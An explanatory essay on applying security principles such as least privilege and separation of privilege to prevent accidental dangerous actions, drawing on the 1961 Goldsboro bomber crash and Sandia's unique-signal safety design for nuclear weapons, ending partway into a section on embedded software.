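# Using security-style limits on authority to prevent accidental dangerous actions

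## Where authority limitation comes from and how it works

Authority limitation restricts which people, or which parts of a system, can carry out a dangerous operation. It comes from security engineering, where it guards against thieves, spies and saboteurs. Safety engineers use it to prevent inadvertent actions, which are dangerous operations that nobody competent and correctly informed meant to happen. A wiring fault, a slip of the hand or a false belief about what is going on can cause one.

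In a program that can arm and detonate a weapon, a mistake in any part, even the display code, might arm the weapon if every part can call the arming routine. Nancy Leveson used this example in *Software Safety* (1986), a survey in *ACM Computing Surveys*, to argue that techniques security engineers had devised against malicious acts could also guard against dangerous accidents. She credited the suggestion to Carl Landwehr, a computer-security researcher, and his one-page 1984 conference note, *Software Safety Is Redundance*.

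Designers first separate the safety-critical routines and data from the rest of the software, then deny the rest any authority over them. For example, the display code cannot call the arming routine, even if the display code contains errors. For the small protected part, Leveson proposed requiring several confirmations, which are separate signals, checks or human acts that must be present before the operation can proceed. Where the system allows it, one of them should be a positive human input, meaning a deliberate act by a person.

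Engineers can limit authority in several ways. An interlock blocks one event until another has happened or a condition holds. Inside a program, designers can require a routine to receive a baton, a token showing that the earlier steps took place, before it runs. They can also route every dangerous command through a safety kernel, a small, protected piece of software.

The separation is useful because nobody can check all of a large program to the standard that a weapon needs. A companion report, Leveson's *Building safe software* (1986), put the reliability of the software of the day orders of magnitude below what safety-critical systems required, and proposed concentrating on the few failures with the worst consequences. This approach helps only if few of the possible failures are catastrophic. It also changes what engineers have to prove. A functional requirement usually describes what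 the system shall do, while a safety requirement must also cover what it shall not do. Leveson thought safety was often easier to specify than complete correctness. In the few proofs completed by then, showing that a program could never reach an unsafe state seemed to take much less work than proving the whole program correct. Such a proof is easier when the program has only one guarded route to the arming routine instead of many.

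Leveson required the person in the human step to have some source of information other than the computer. Suppose a faulty program wrongly reports a target, and the same program draws the operator's screen. The operator reads the screen and presses the button. This is a deliberate act that meets the formal requirement, but the same fault caused both the request and the approval. A second radar, or a telephone call to someone on the spot, would let the operator check the report before pressing the button.

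### The two security principles

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for protecting stored data from unauthorized use. Leveson's steps amount to applying two of them to dangerous machinery.

Least privilege means giving each program or user only the access its task needs. In their security paper, Saltzer and Schroeder say the principle's main effect is that it "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error". It also reduces interactions among privileged programs, which makes unintended uses of a privilege less likely, and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. Display code that cannot call the arming routine follows this principle.

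Separation of privilege is the principle that an operation should need two or more separate approvals. Roger Needham pointed out its relevance to computers in 1973, and Saltzer and Schroeder explained it with a lock that takes two keys. Once the lock is shut, its owner can keep the keys apart and make different programs, organizations or people responsible for them. Then no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Their examples are the bank safe-deposit box and the defense system that fires a nuclear weapon only if two people give the correct command. Most of the protection comes from keeping the keys apart.

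Some of the other principles also apply to accidents, though less explicitly. Under fail-safe defaults, the system refuses any action that nobody has explicitly permitted. A design mistake in such a system tends to cause a refusal, which somebody soon notices, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden actions tends to let something through and may go unnoticed in normal use. Complete mediation requires the system to check every access, including those during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. If technicians have a maintenance shortcut to the arming routine, the confirmations on the normal route cannot prevent an accident on the shortcut.

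### Accidents and attackers

Protection that is good enough against accidents may still be worthless against deliberate attacks, because an attacker, unlike an accident, looks for a way around it and needs to find only one. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that many data-processing systems of the 1970s had features to prevent mistakes, and that these might work so well that any breach would probably be deliberate, but they still refused to call such systems secure.

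They illustrate the difference between accidents and attacks with a four-letter password, which has 26⁴, or 456,976, possible combinations. Someone who leans on the keyboard and types four random letters has about a 1 in 457,000 chance of entering the right ones, so the password is a respectable safeguard against accidents. An attacker whose computer tries a million passwords a second can try every combination in under half a second. A pattern meant only to stop accidents also doesn't need to be secret. The unique signal, the fixed sequence of separately sent events that a nuclear weapon's safety switch must receive, only has to be very unlikely to arise by accident.

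Frama-C's *Security and safety* (2012), a post from the makers of a tool for analyzing C programs, says that a safety engineer works against a "harsh but neutral universe". In that setting, layers of mediocre protection add up because their probabilities of failure multiply. In the post's example, an airport security agency that had only accidents to deal with could rely on enough layers of poor detectors. Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* covers the opposite extreme, networks in which a hostile opponent can alter messages at will. It compares the task to programming a computer whose answers are wrong "at the most inconvenient possible moment".

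Kevin Driscoll, an engineer at Honeywell, thought the contrast between safety and security was overdone. In a message quoted in *The Intertwining of Safety and Security* (Johnson, 2016), he argued that once a system has to meet very low failure rates, chance and nature can produce anything the worst human adversary could, except a coordinated attack on independent components. A mechanical limiter on a motor's speed fits his argument, since it prevents overspeeding whether a bug or an intruder sent the command.

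Driscoll's exception is the important part for authority limitation, because separate confirmations are supposed to be independent components. An attacker can plan to steal both keys, but an accident will turn both only through an extraordinary coincidence or a common cause, which is a single fault, event or false belief that satisfies or defeats several confirmations at once. The safety engineer can therefore ignore deliberate attacks, but still has to find every common cause that could affect both keys.

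### What a second confirmation is worth

Suppose a stray command reaches the arming routine, and each of two confirmations is wrongly present with probability *p*. If the confirmations are independent, meaning that one being wrongly present doesn't make the other more likely to be, then both are wrongly present with probability *p*². If *p* is 0.001, requiring one confirmation lets through one stray command in a thousand, and requiring two lets through one in a million.

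Now suppose that a share *b* of those failures has a common cause that satisfies both confirmations together. The rest remain independent, and the probability that both are wrongly present becomes about

((1 − *b*)*p*)² + *bp*

With *p* at 0.001 and *b* at 0.05, the squared term is about 0.0000009 and the other term is 0.00005. Their total is about fifty times the figure for independent failures, and almost all of it comes from the 5% of failures that the confirmations share.

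Confirmations can also block an action that everybody wants. If two independent confirmations each do this 1% of the time, together they block 1 − 0.99², or about 2%, of wanted actions. These numbers are illustrative, not measured from a real system, but the pattern holds over a wide range of values.

| Arrangement | Chance that a stray command gets through | Wanted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
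| One confirmation | 0.001 | 1% |
| Two, fully independent | 0.000001 | about 2% |
| Two, 5% of failures shared | about 0.00005 | about 2% |
| Three, 5% of failures shared by all | about 0.00005 | about 3% |
| Two, 1% of failures shared | about 0.00001 | about 2% |

The third confirmation is nearly worthless here because it lowers the risk by less than 2% and blocks another wanted action in every hundred. Cutting the shared failures from 5% to 1% lowers the risk more than fourfold and blocks nothing extra. However many confirmations a designer adds, the risk never falls below *bp*, so together they can lower it by at most a factor of 1/*b* compared with a single confirmation, which is twenty in this case. When *b* is 1, extra confirmations don't help and the risk stays at *p*, as it does for the operator who sees only what the faulty computer displays.

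Aviation provides a real example of a large *b*. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes a Lockheed L-1011 airliner flying out of Miami that lost oil pressure in all three engines at once. Mechanics had installed new oil plugs in all three engines and left the O-rings off every plug, so the extra engines did not provide the margin they appeared to offer against the failure of any one.

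There is no reference value for *b*, and it is hard to measure. In the worked example, an engineer would have to wait for about 20,000 stray commands, on average, to see one shared failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, ran into the same problem at NASA with fault-tolerant software, which uses several separately written programs to do the same job and assumes they will fail independently. Experiments cannot justify that assumption at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need, and Butler and Finelli considered the subjective arguments for it too weak to make it an axiom. The same caution seems right for confirmations. A claim that two of them are independent should rest on differences an inspector can identify, such as separate sensors on separate power supplies, and even then the 0.000001 in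 the table is a best case.

### The conflict with reliability

Leveson's survey also drew attention to the blocked actions, by describing a conflict between safety and reliability. Reliability is the probability that a component does what its specification requires, over a given time and under given conditions. No single fault should prevent a reliable weapon from working when its owners want it to, whereas a single fault should be enough to leave a safe weapon inert. Every added confirmation makes the weapon safer but less reliable.

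Dulac and colleagues make the same point about engineering in general, using the example of an aircraft carrier. A navy could lower its accident rate by slowing down landings, waiting for perfect weather and letting only its most experienced pilots land. The carrier would then be very safe, but hardly anyone could train for combat on it.

Reliable parts also don't guarantee a safe system. NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed on arrival. As its legs unfolded during the descent, they generated spurious signals, which the software treated as the sign of touchdown, and it shut off the engines. Dulac and colleagues stress that the legs and the software both performed correctly, but nobody had accounted for the interaction between them. The shutdown command depended on a signal that an ordinary step of the descent could produce by itself. An identical second sensor on the same legs might well have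 produced the same signal, so it would not have been reliable confirmation.

Whether a second confirmation is worthwhile depends on how often stray commands occur compared with wanted ones. In the worked example with 5% of failures shared, going from one confirmation to two prevents about 0.00095 accidents per stray command and blocks about 0.0099 of the wanted actions that would otherwise have gone ahead. If wanted commands outnumber stray ones by a thousand to one, an accident has to be roughly ten thousand times as bad as a blocked action to justify the second confirmation. An accidental nuclear detonation easily meets that threshold, but deleting a file that has a backup does not.

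Authority limitation works best where doing nothing is safe, as it is for a weapon in storage. It is harder to apply where failing to act is also dangerous. Leveson's *Building safe software* lists both inadvertently activating something and failing to perform a required function as control faults. Requiring confirmation before an action makes the first fault less likely but the second more likely. For instance, an aircraft's automatic wheel brakes must stay off late in the take-off run and come on after landing. If they engage only after several signs of touchdown, including wheel spin, and a wet runway keeps the wheels from spinning up, the aircraft rolls on without braking.

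### Where it ranks among safety measures

System-safety engineers follow an order of precedence, in which the first choice is to remove a hazard. If they cannot, they try to prevent it from arising, then to control it once it has arisen, and only after that do they rely on warnings and on people who know how to respond to them. Authority limitation is mostly a form of prevention, since the weapon is still there and can still go off. *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Leveson, Nautilus Institute, 2019) starts with removal. It recommends keeping software in nuclear command systems to a minimum wherever engineers can use hardware that they are better able to assure, which removes a possible source of stray commands.

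Dulac and colleagues count redundancy and protection systems "among the least effective and the most costly approaches" to designing for safety, which seems at first to be a decisive objection to adding confirmations. Part of their argument comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unforeseen ways and where problems spread quickly, and that extra safety devices make such systems even more complex. In 1966, for example, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke loose at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan and stopped the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

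They also argue that redundancy protects against random component failures but not against a design error that every copy shares. In most accidents involving software, they say, the program did exactly what its programmers intended, and the mistake was in the requirements. Redundancy can also lead people to take more risks. The managers who launched the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather relied partly on a secondary O-ring to hold if the primary one failed, but the primary's failure led the secondary to fail too.

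Yet the same paper lists "interlocks of various kinds" among the most effective approaches, along with replacing hazardous materials and removing needless complexity. This is more consistent than it seems, because interlocks differ from redundancy in the usual sense. Redundancy duplicates a part, such as an airliner's engine, so that the function continues when one copy fails. An interlock stops the function unless a condition holds. Either redundant copy can act alone, whereas required confirmations must all agree before the system acts. Still, the title of Landwehr's note uses "redundance" for software safety, and the distinction is not sharp in practice, since an interlock that an engineer adds to a finished machine is much like a protection system.

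Dulac and colleagues support the ranking by citing Leveson's book *Safeware* and describing accidents. The accidents are convincing evidence that redundancy can fail and can even cause the damage itself, but they cannot show how many other accidents it prevented. Without that number, nobody can say how redundancy compares with the alternatives.

The specific complaints apply unevenly to authority limitation. Those about common causes and overconfidence apply in full to a stack of confirmations, and the arithmetic above supports the same caution about adding a third or fourth. The complaint about complexity applies to any confirmation that adds new parts. It barely applies to the first step of Leveson's proposal, because denying the display code access to the arming routine removes a connection from the system without replacing it.

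## Arming a nuclear weapon

On January 24, 1961, the right wing of a B-52 bomber failed during an airborne alert mission near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and the aircraft broke up. Two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs, each with a yield of nearly four megatons, fell out. One came down under its parachute and took little damage, while the other fell free and broke apart on impact. Neither produced a nuclear explosion, but the crash had triggered several arming steps, including one that normally required a person to perform it.

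### What the crash did to each bomb

A Mark 39 bomb had to go through several steps before it could fire. *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) reprints a description of them from a 1987 review by R. N. Brodie of Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the arming and safety systems of American nuclear weapons. First, a crew member pulled a lanyard that ran from the cockpit to the bomb and removed a safing pin from a generator. The generator came on when the bomb left the aircraft. As the bomb fell, pressure-sensitive switches operated, its parachute opened, a timer ran, and batteries started. On impact, a crush switch sent the firing signal. The bomb would still not detonate unless a crew member had also used a cockpit control to turn its ready-safe switch to "armed".

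Only a horizontal pull could remove the pin, which should have made accidental removal unlikely. At Goldsboro, the weapons bay twisted as the aircraft broke up, pulling the pin out.

| Step | Normal cause | Parachute bomb | Free-falling bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safing pin comes out | Crew member pulls a lanyard | Break-up of the aircraft | Break-up of the aircraft, though accounts differ |
| Parachute opens, timer starts the high-voltage battery | Bomb falls with its generator on | Happened | Did not happen |
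| Firing signal on impact | Crush switch | Happened | No high-voltage power |
| Ready-safe switch turns to "armed" | Crew member uses a cockpit control | Stayed at "safe" | Impact turned it to "armed" and damaged its contacts |

J. M. de Montmollin and W. R. Hoagland of Sandia analyzed both bombs in February 1961. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) summarizes their finding that only the ready-safe switch kept the parachute bomb from detonating. The free-falling bomb's ready-safe switch was also at "safe" until the impact rotated its drum to "armed". The same impact damaged the contacts, which had to be intact for a detonation.

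Parker Jones reviewed the accident in a 1969 memo. Vermont Public's *Document Sheds New Light on the Time the U.S. Almost Nuked Itself* (2013) identifies Jones as the supervisor of Sandia's nuclear weapons safety department. Jones counted four safety mechanisms on the parachute bomb and concluded that the break-up and the fall had defeated three of them, leaving only a "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch". Weaver, in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, a history by a Sandia engineer, adds that Jones knew of several weapons that had flown with this switch already armed because of shorted wires or human error. In an internal Sandia film that Wellerstein transcribes, engineers say the switch had operated inadvertently more than thirty times. Those incidents can't be converted into odds for Goldsboro without knowing how many flights they came from, but the switch was clearly not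 a near-certain barrier.

The accounts disagree on some details. Brodie wrote that the break-up pulled the pin from one bomb, but according to the Archive's summary of the 1961 analysis, the pins came out of both. Brodie also wrote that the conventional explosive in the free-falling bomb detonated on impact. Sandia's *Accident Report of B52G Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base North Carolina* (1961) records no detonation of either weapon, and it probably deserves more weight because it came from a trip to the site that began on the day of the crash. The Archive also revised its account of how close the free-falling bomb came to a nuclear explosion. Boing Boing's *New truths revealed about 1961* (2014) carries the original wording, that the weapon could have detonated if the shock had not damaged the contacts. The Archive updated its page a day later and now describes that bomb as not close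 to detonation. These differences do not affect Jones's main conclusion, which concerned the parachute bomb.

### Four mechanisms and one cause

In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff had called the risk of an inadvertent detonation a "negligible factor", partly because four separate control mechanisms had to work before a weapon would go off. Goldsboro showed that such a count is a poor guide to the risk. The pin, the generator and the pressure switches all responded to a bomb leaving an aircraft and falling, whether or not the crew had dropped it on purpose. The break-up was therefore a common cause that satisfied three of Jones's four mechanisms together. None of the three had to malfunction for this to happen, and neither did the leg sensors on the Mars Polar Lander.

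The two-person rule did not help at Goldsboro either, because no person took any of the arming steps there. The rule requires two authorized people for sensitive steps, so that nobody who is confused, bored or deranged can take one alone. In a letter of February 1959, General Thomas Power, who commanded the Strategic Air Command and its bombers, judged an accidental detonation "extremely remote" and gave this "Two-Man Policy" as one of the reasons. The rule applies separation of privilege to people, and it protects against one person's slip or impulse. It is also weak when both people believe the same false thing, as they may during a false attack warning.

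The lanyards let the crew pull the pins from the cockpit. Power had complained about them in his letter and proposed arrangements better suited to operations, and a program to remove them was already under way when the bomber crashed. The 1961 analysts urged the Air Force to speed up the removal because they worried that the airframe could also pull the pins through the lanyards.

### The 1968 requirement

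Older bombs had a simpler safeguard. Crews kept the nuclear core apart from the rest of the weapon until shortly before use, and a bomb without its core could not produce a nuclear explosion, even in a crash. In the late 1950s designers moved to sealed weapons with the core already inside, which were quicker to use and needed less maintenance. These weapons relied on switches instead of physical separation to prevent an accidental nuclear explosion.

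Officials then had to decide how safe the switches should be, but for years they could not agree on what a safety figure meant. Weaver recounts that some agencies calculated the chance of a detonation assuming an accident had already happened, while others multiplied in the chance of the accident. It was also unclear whether a figure covered one weapon or the whole stockpile, and one year or a lifetime. Carl Walske, the assistant to the secretary of defense for atomic energy, settled the matter in 1968. Before a weapon receives its pre-arm signal, the probability of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million per accident in abnormal conditions such as a crash or a fire.

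The phrase "per accident" makes the requirement strict. A designer cannot meet it by arguing that bombers seldom crash, because the calculation starts from the assumption that the bomber has crashed.

Engineers cannot show by testing that a device meets a required failure rate below one in a million. To do so with 95% confidence, they would have to put about three million devices through accidents without a single failure. The historical record cannot show it either. Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, counts 32 American accidents that set off or burned a weapon's conventional explosive or spread radioactive material, none of which produced any nuclear yield. These were not fair tests of a single design, but even if they had been, the record would be compatible with a detonation rate as high as 9% per accident.

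Sandia's engineers decided that no single safety device could achieve a failure rate of one in a million accidents. Cooper (2002), a Sandia engineer, explains in *Mathematical Aspects of Unique Signal Assessment* that they chose to give each weapon two safety subsystems and aimed to make each one significantly better than one in a thousand. He calls it indefensible to multiply the two figures unless the subsystems are independent. By the common-cause formula given earlier, if two subsystems each failed once in a thousand accidents and one in a thousand of those failures were common to both, they would fail together about twice in a million accidents, double the target rate.

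To keep the two apart, Sandia has different designers work on their main switches, uses different operating principles, and tries to make the switches respond differently to heat, shock and stray electricity. The separation is incomplete because both switches come from the same laboratory and production agency, so a mistaken assumption in either place could affect both.

Earlier designers had mistakenly assumed that soldered joints would come open in a fire, and that a short circuit to ground would leave the weapon a dud. Sandia's safety department began testing parts around the time of Walske's requirement. It found that circuit boards melted and shorted to new places, wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch, and impacts or stray signals could force switches closed. The department filled a "burned board room" with the results to show to managers and visiting officials.

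The design that followed puts the parts needed for a detonation behind a barrier that keeps out electrical energy. A switch called a strong link controls whether energy can pass through the barrier. The strong link is built to stay safe when damaged, but no switch survives every fire. At least one essential part inside the barrier is therefore a weak link, which fails permanently before the barrier or the strong link does. It may, for example, contain a material that melts at a temperature they can withstand. The weapon is then either isolated from electrical energy or unable to use it.

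### How the unique signal works

A strong link still has to open when the owners of the weapon want it to. After Goldsboro, a falling bomb could no longer count as evidence of that. Donnell describes the answer as a signal that gives an unambiguous indication of human intent and that an accident is very unlikely to imitate. Spray and Cooper (1992), in *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons*, set out how it should work:

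1. An operator inserts a separate component, such as a memory key, that holds the pattern. Until then the key stays physically apart from the weapon system.
2. A reader sends the first event in the pattern. Each event is one of two types, which engineers call A and B.
3. The wires and computers between the operator and the weapon pass the event along. They don't store it, count it or combine it with any other event.
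4. The strong link compares the event with the first position in its own pattern, which in a typical design is cut into steel teeth. If the event is right, the mechanism advances one position and waits. If it is wrong, the mechanism locks in a safe position, and no electrical signal can reset it.
5. The reader sends the next event, and so on. Only after 24 correct events in a row does the strong link open the way for the arming signals.

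Spray and Cooper compare this to a maze with 24 forks, where nobody can go back and any wrong turn is a dead end. An accident can easily generate single events, and the designers don't try to prevent that. They rely on the fact that an accident is very unlikely to generate all 24 events in the right order.

The third step uses authority limitation. A bomber has many wires and computers between the cockpit and the bomb, and nobody can predict how all of them will behave in a fire. If none of them holds the pattern, they can't send it, so engineers don't have to analyze them for accidents and can concentrate on the key and the strong link, much as Leveson wanted programmers to concentrate on a small protected part of the software.

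Sandia's engineers therefore resisted having any copy of the pattern along the way, even a useful one. Crews, for instance, want to know whether a signal has gone through correctly, and some weapon systems returned a single bit meaning "right" or "wrong". Cooper considered a damaged system in which one fault feeds in random patterns at fifty a second and another happens to connect the "right" answer to something that captures the pattern. In a month the system would make about 130 million tries, and under Cooper's rough assumptions it would almost certainly find the correct pattern. When the check instead returned 48 bits for the operator to compare with a written record, the estimated probability fell to between about 2 in a million and 1 in 7,000.

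Sending the events separately is just as important. Stan Spray explained why with a telephone analogy. Suppose a dangerous machine starts when it receives the word "Albuquerque" by telephone, and a crossed line may connect it to other people's conversations. Nobody can stop those people from mentioning Albuquerque. But if the machine needs eleven separate calls with one letter in each, the crossed line has to produce the right letter eleven times. In the 1980s, when weapons began to use digital messages, communications engineers were tempted to save effort by packing several events into one message. After a long review, Sandia's directors wrote in 1989 that each of the 24 events needed its own message.

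### Why Sandia does not credit (1/2)^24

Twenty-four two-valued events can form 2^24, or about 16.8 million, patterns. If an accident produced events like fair coin tosses, the chance of the right pattern would be (1/2)^24, or about 6 in 100 million. Sandia assumes a much higher chance, about one in a thousand, that the whole safety subsystem would fail.

Equipment damaged in an accident may produce some signals more readily than others because of its layout and materials, and nobody knows in advance which ones. Spray and Cooper insist that "unknown" does not mean "random". They consider a hypothetical pattern with 23 events of one type and one of the other. A fault that produced the common type 23 times in 24 would generate this pattern about once in 64 attempts. An alternating pattern would be worse, because a loose live wire swinging between two others might generate the whole thing.

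Engineers can make an accidental match less likely by choosing the pattern carefully. If 12 events are A and 12 are B, and a fault produces A with probability *q* independently each time, the chance of the full pattern is *q*¹²(1 − *q*)¹². This is largest when *q* is one half, so a bias toward either event makes a match less likely. Modern patterns also balance the pairs, so that A follows A about as often as B follows A. For such a pattern, Cooper calculates that a fault whose next event depends on the last one could produce a match with a probability of at most about 1.2 in 10 million. With a rough allowance for more complicated dependence, the figure rises to about 1 in 40,000, some 400 times the coin-toss estimate.

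Using only two types of event also helps. Cooper compares a pattern of four events drawn from four types with a pattern of eight events drawn from two. Each has a nominal 1 in 256 chance of arising at random. If one event can influence the next, that chance could be as high as 1 in 4 for the four-type pattern, but at most 1 in 216 for a well-chosen two-type pattern.

Statistical tests don't catch every bad pattern. Cooper gives one that passes the usual tests for randomness but differs in only one position from the output of a very common and simple circuit. Sandia's staff therefore also check candidates by eye and may reject one just because it makes them uncomfortable. Of the 16.8 million patterns, several dozen pass the first screening, and fewer than two dozen are different enough from one another to use together.

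The larger reason for the modest credit is that an accident may not need the signal at all. It can bend the strong link open or send current around it. If *I* is the chance that the accident generates the pattern, *E* the chance of an electrical bypass and *M* the chance of a mechanical one, and the three are independent, the subsystem fails with probability

1 − (1 − *I*)(1 − *E*)(1 − *M*)

Suppose *E* and *M* are each 0.0003. The total is then about 0.0006, and the coin-toss value of *I* contributes 0.01% of it. Even the pessimistic 1 in 40,000 contributes only about 4%. Almost all the risk is in the hardware (*E* and *M*), so 24 events are enough and a longer signal would add almost no safety.

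### Double intent

With two subsystems, there are two strong links to open. In early designs, a human signal opened one, and measurements of the weapon's flight, such as motor firing or a particular turn, opened the other. This had the same problem as Goldsboro, since an accident can resemble a flight. The flight events were not independent either, because many happen in a fixed order, so one tends to cause the next.

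For the B77 and B83 bombs in the late 1970s, Sandia mixed the human signal into the one generated by the flight. This prevented a flight alone from opening the second strong link, but it also tied the two subsystems together. By the early 1980s Sandia preferred what it called double intent, in which people generate two independent unique signals, one for each strong link. The two patterns have to be unrelated, because otherwise a pattern produced by a fault might easily be turned into the other one. The Pershing II missile was the first weapon to use a form of double intent.

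Other programs adopted double intent only in part. For the SRAM II missile, which never entered service, the Air Force agreed to supply two separate signals, though they were not independent. Cooper still thought this was a step in the right direction. But a fault in the signals' shared source could have reached both strong links, so they would have given less protection than two independent signals. Even true double intent protects only against equipment faults, because a crew that wrongly believes it has a valid order to arm the weapon will send both signals.

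### Two rejected designs

Cooper's report describes several designs from outside Sandia that were meant to supply or strengthen unique signals. The descriptions are simplified and come from an advocate of the method the designs departed from, but readers can check the flaws with arithmetic.

One design was meant to supply both signals for double intent, 48 events in all, from a keypad. The operator pressed five number keys, and software expanded the digits into the 48 events through elaborate table lookups and other manipulations. In theory there were 2^48, or about 280 trillion, possible sequences. Cooper analyzed the algorithm and found that the strong links were affected only by whether each digit was odd or even, an unintended flaw that the software's complexity had hidden. Of the 100,000 possible five-digit entries, 3,125 would have opened both links. Someone pressing number keys at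 random would therefore have had a 1 in 32 chance of opening them, when the requirement was one in a million.

The keypad design violated the principle that each event must have a separate cause. A single keystroke influenced many events, so 48 events gave no more protection than five odd-or-even choices. The two subsystems were also not independent, because the same five keystrokes drove both.

A similar keypad converted eight keystrokes into a 47-event signal for an older strong link. Its designers assumed that each keystroke was an independent choice among 16 keys, which gave a probability of about 2 in 10 billion. Cooper assumed instead that only the seven keys in use mattered and that each keystroke made the next one fairly likely, and got about 1 in 270. Neither number is reliable, but changing the assumptions slightly moved the answer by seven orders of magnitude. Perry D'Antonio of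 Sandia asked the analysts whether they thought surrounding the keypad with more unused keys would make it safer still.

The other design had the software run 429 tests before sending the unique signal. For example, a hardware switch had to be in the correct position, the computer had to be in the correct phase, and the message had to carry the right address. If any test failed, the software would send nothing. The designers treated each test as a coin toss, so they put the probability of all 429 passing by accident at 2^−429, or about 7 in 10^130.

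However, the computer carried out every test in the same way. It subtracted a reference value from the value under test and checked a single flag bit, where zero meant that the test had passed. If damage left that bit stuck at zero, all 429 tests would pass. The tests were therefore not independent, and together they were no more reliable than the flag bit.

Cooper reports that contractors made three proposals of this general kind, and that all three failed because their designers had overlooked a bypass. Cooper also quotes a warning that such tiny probabilities show only that a system is "not going to fail by the ways considered", which here did not include a stuck bit. Cooper concluded that, in an accident, extra checks in ordinary software add practically nothing to a strong link, because nobody can be very sure that the software will still be working properly.

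### Public patterns and secret codes

Unlike a password, the unique signal's pattern is usually unclassified, and Sandia has printed examples in public reports. The pattern doesn't need to be secret because it protects against accidents such as fires, and against people who might set something off without meaning harm. Spray and Cooper want seals and conspicuous indicators at the operator's controls to guard against the "friendly fiddler", and they say explicitly that these are not meant to stop a determined adversary. Weaver mentions that crew members could turn the old ready-safe switches by bumping the control, or by playing with it when bored.

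A permissive action link is a lock that needs a secret code. Its main purpose is to stop people who have a weapon, but no authority to use it, from setting it off. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that President Kennedy ordered the locks to reduce the risk of both accidental and unauthorized detonation. A lock may well prevent some accidents, but it gives no protection in a crash after the crew has entered the correct code, or at any time against a short circuit that bypasses it.

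The two devices also have opposite requirements for their patterns. A secret code should come from a huge set and be easy to change. The unique signal comes from a set of fewer than two dozen, which is far too small for a secret code, and it is normally fixed for the life of the strong link. A code chosen at random might be nearly all one value. That would matter little for security if nobody could guess it, but it would give very poor protection against a fault that repeats itself.

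Encryption is another security measure that does not help with safety. Spray and Cooper note that it does nothing to prevent a detonation in an accident. It can do harm if the whole pattern is encrypted as one block, because the events are then no longer sent separately and the encrypted pattern lacks the properties that engineers chose the original for. Where a communication link has to be encrypted for other reasons, Spray and Cooper want each event encrypted on its own.

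The useful part of security for safety engineers is therefore its structure. Keeping the arming pattern out of every part of the aircraft that doesn't need it applies least privilege, and requiring two separate signals applies separation of privilege. Secrecy and very large numbers of combinations protect against someone guessing, but accidents don't involve guessing. Security measures also did not prevent the problem at Goldsboro. Donnell writes that a military commission called for better safety in the late 1950s, but that most of the small changes that followed were aimed at deliberate misuse by an enemy or an insider.

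### The military's objection

Military officers objected that such safeguards would make weapons less reliable. Weapons engineers call this conflict the "always/never" problem, because a weapon must always work on command and never go off otherwise. In the late 1950s, Sandia proposed equipping missile warheads with switches that would sense the conditions of flight, and the Army replied that another switch would hurt reliability. General Power wrote in 1959 about finding a "point of balance" between safety on one side and reliability and quick reaction on the other.

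The unique signal worsens the conflict because one wrong event disables the weapon. Suppose, for illustration, that each event has a 1 in 10,000 chance of arriving corrupted. Over the 48 events of double intent, about one weapon in 200 would lock and fail to arm on a genuine order. Engineers can lower the error rate with ordinary error correction, as long as they apply it to one event at a time. The separate key is a concession to the people who have to use it. A two-key keypad, with one key press per event, would have satisfied the safety principles, but Spray and Cooper thought it obviously impractical to expect an operator to enter the pattern that way.

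Sandia also made larger concessions. Some bomber crews needed to be able to arm a weapon, then make it safe again if plans changed. Sandia built a strong link that could be reset after a wrong event, but this gave a fault repeated chances to produce the right signal. The designers compensated by lengthening the signal to 47 events and making the device slow, so that even a fault running undetected for 30 days would be very unlikely to produce the full signal. Spray and Cooper acknowledge that such a device can delay an accident but cannot rule it out.

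None of these accounts gives a measured figure for how much the safeguards reduce reliability, so the loss is hard to estimate. But nuclear weapons have an unusual balance between stray and wanted commands, since nobody has ordered one used in war since 1945 and there have been dozens of accidents. The best counterargument is that deterrence depends on an enemy believing the weapons will work, so reliability matters even when nobody fires them.

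The objection, along with cost, delayed the new designs for decades. In the mid-1970s Sandia found that it could not predict how likely some existing weapons were to detonate in certain accidents. Senior officials reasoned that no weapon had ever detonated by accident, so they chose to study the problem further and replace the weapons gradually. Later in the decade, Sandia reported that four types of weapon still needed urgent attention. By 1990, more than twenty years after Goldsboro prompted the rethinking, only half the American stockpile had the new safety system.

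One change came much faster. The Air Force ended its airborne alert flights the day after a B-52 carrying four nuclear weapons crashed and burned near Thule, Greenland, in January 1968, contaminating the ice. Ending the flights left the Air Force somewhat less ready, but it required no new parts in any weapon and removed the risk that a bomber on airborne alert would break up and drop its bombs.

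## Embedded software that must act only when authorized

A strong link checks its pattern mechanically, using steel teeth. Many other machines control dangerous operations with an embedded system, a small computer built into the machine. The checks and the dangerous command may share a chip, and damage to that chip can both defeat the checks and issue the command. *Command Interleaving for Environment Induced Fault Mitigation in High Consequence Embedded Software* (Williams, 2026) proposes a design for such systems. Williams, who works at Sandia, applies much of the reasoning behind the unique signal to ordinary electronics.

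The design is for operations that may happen at most once, and only after a person has authorized them. Examples include opening the outer airlock door of a space station, releasing the safety restraint on a roller coaster, and destroying the encryption key in a crashed police drone. Each is part of the machine's job, but nobody can undo it. Williams would rather the operation never happen than happen early, twice or without permission.

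### How one flipped bit can start the operation

A charged particle passing through a transistor, electrical noise, or rapid switching on a neighboring line can flip a stored bit. If that bit is part of a running program, the processor may reset, halt or report an error, all of which are fairly safe. But it may also keep running and carry out valid instructions at the wrong time, which is dangerous.

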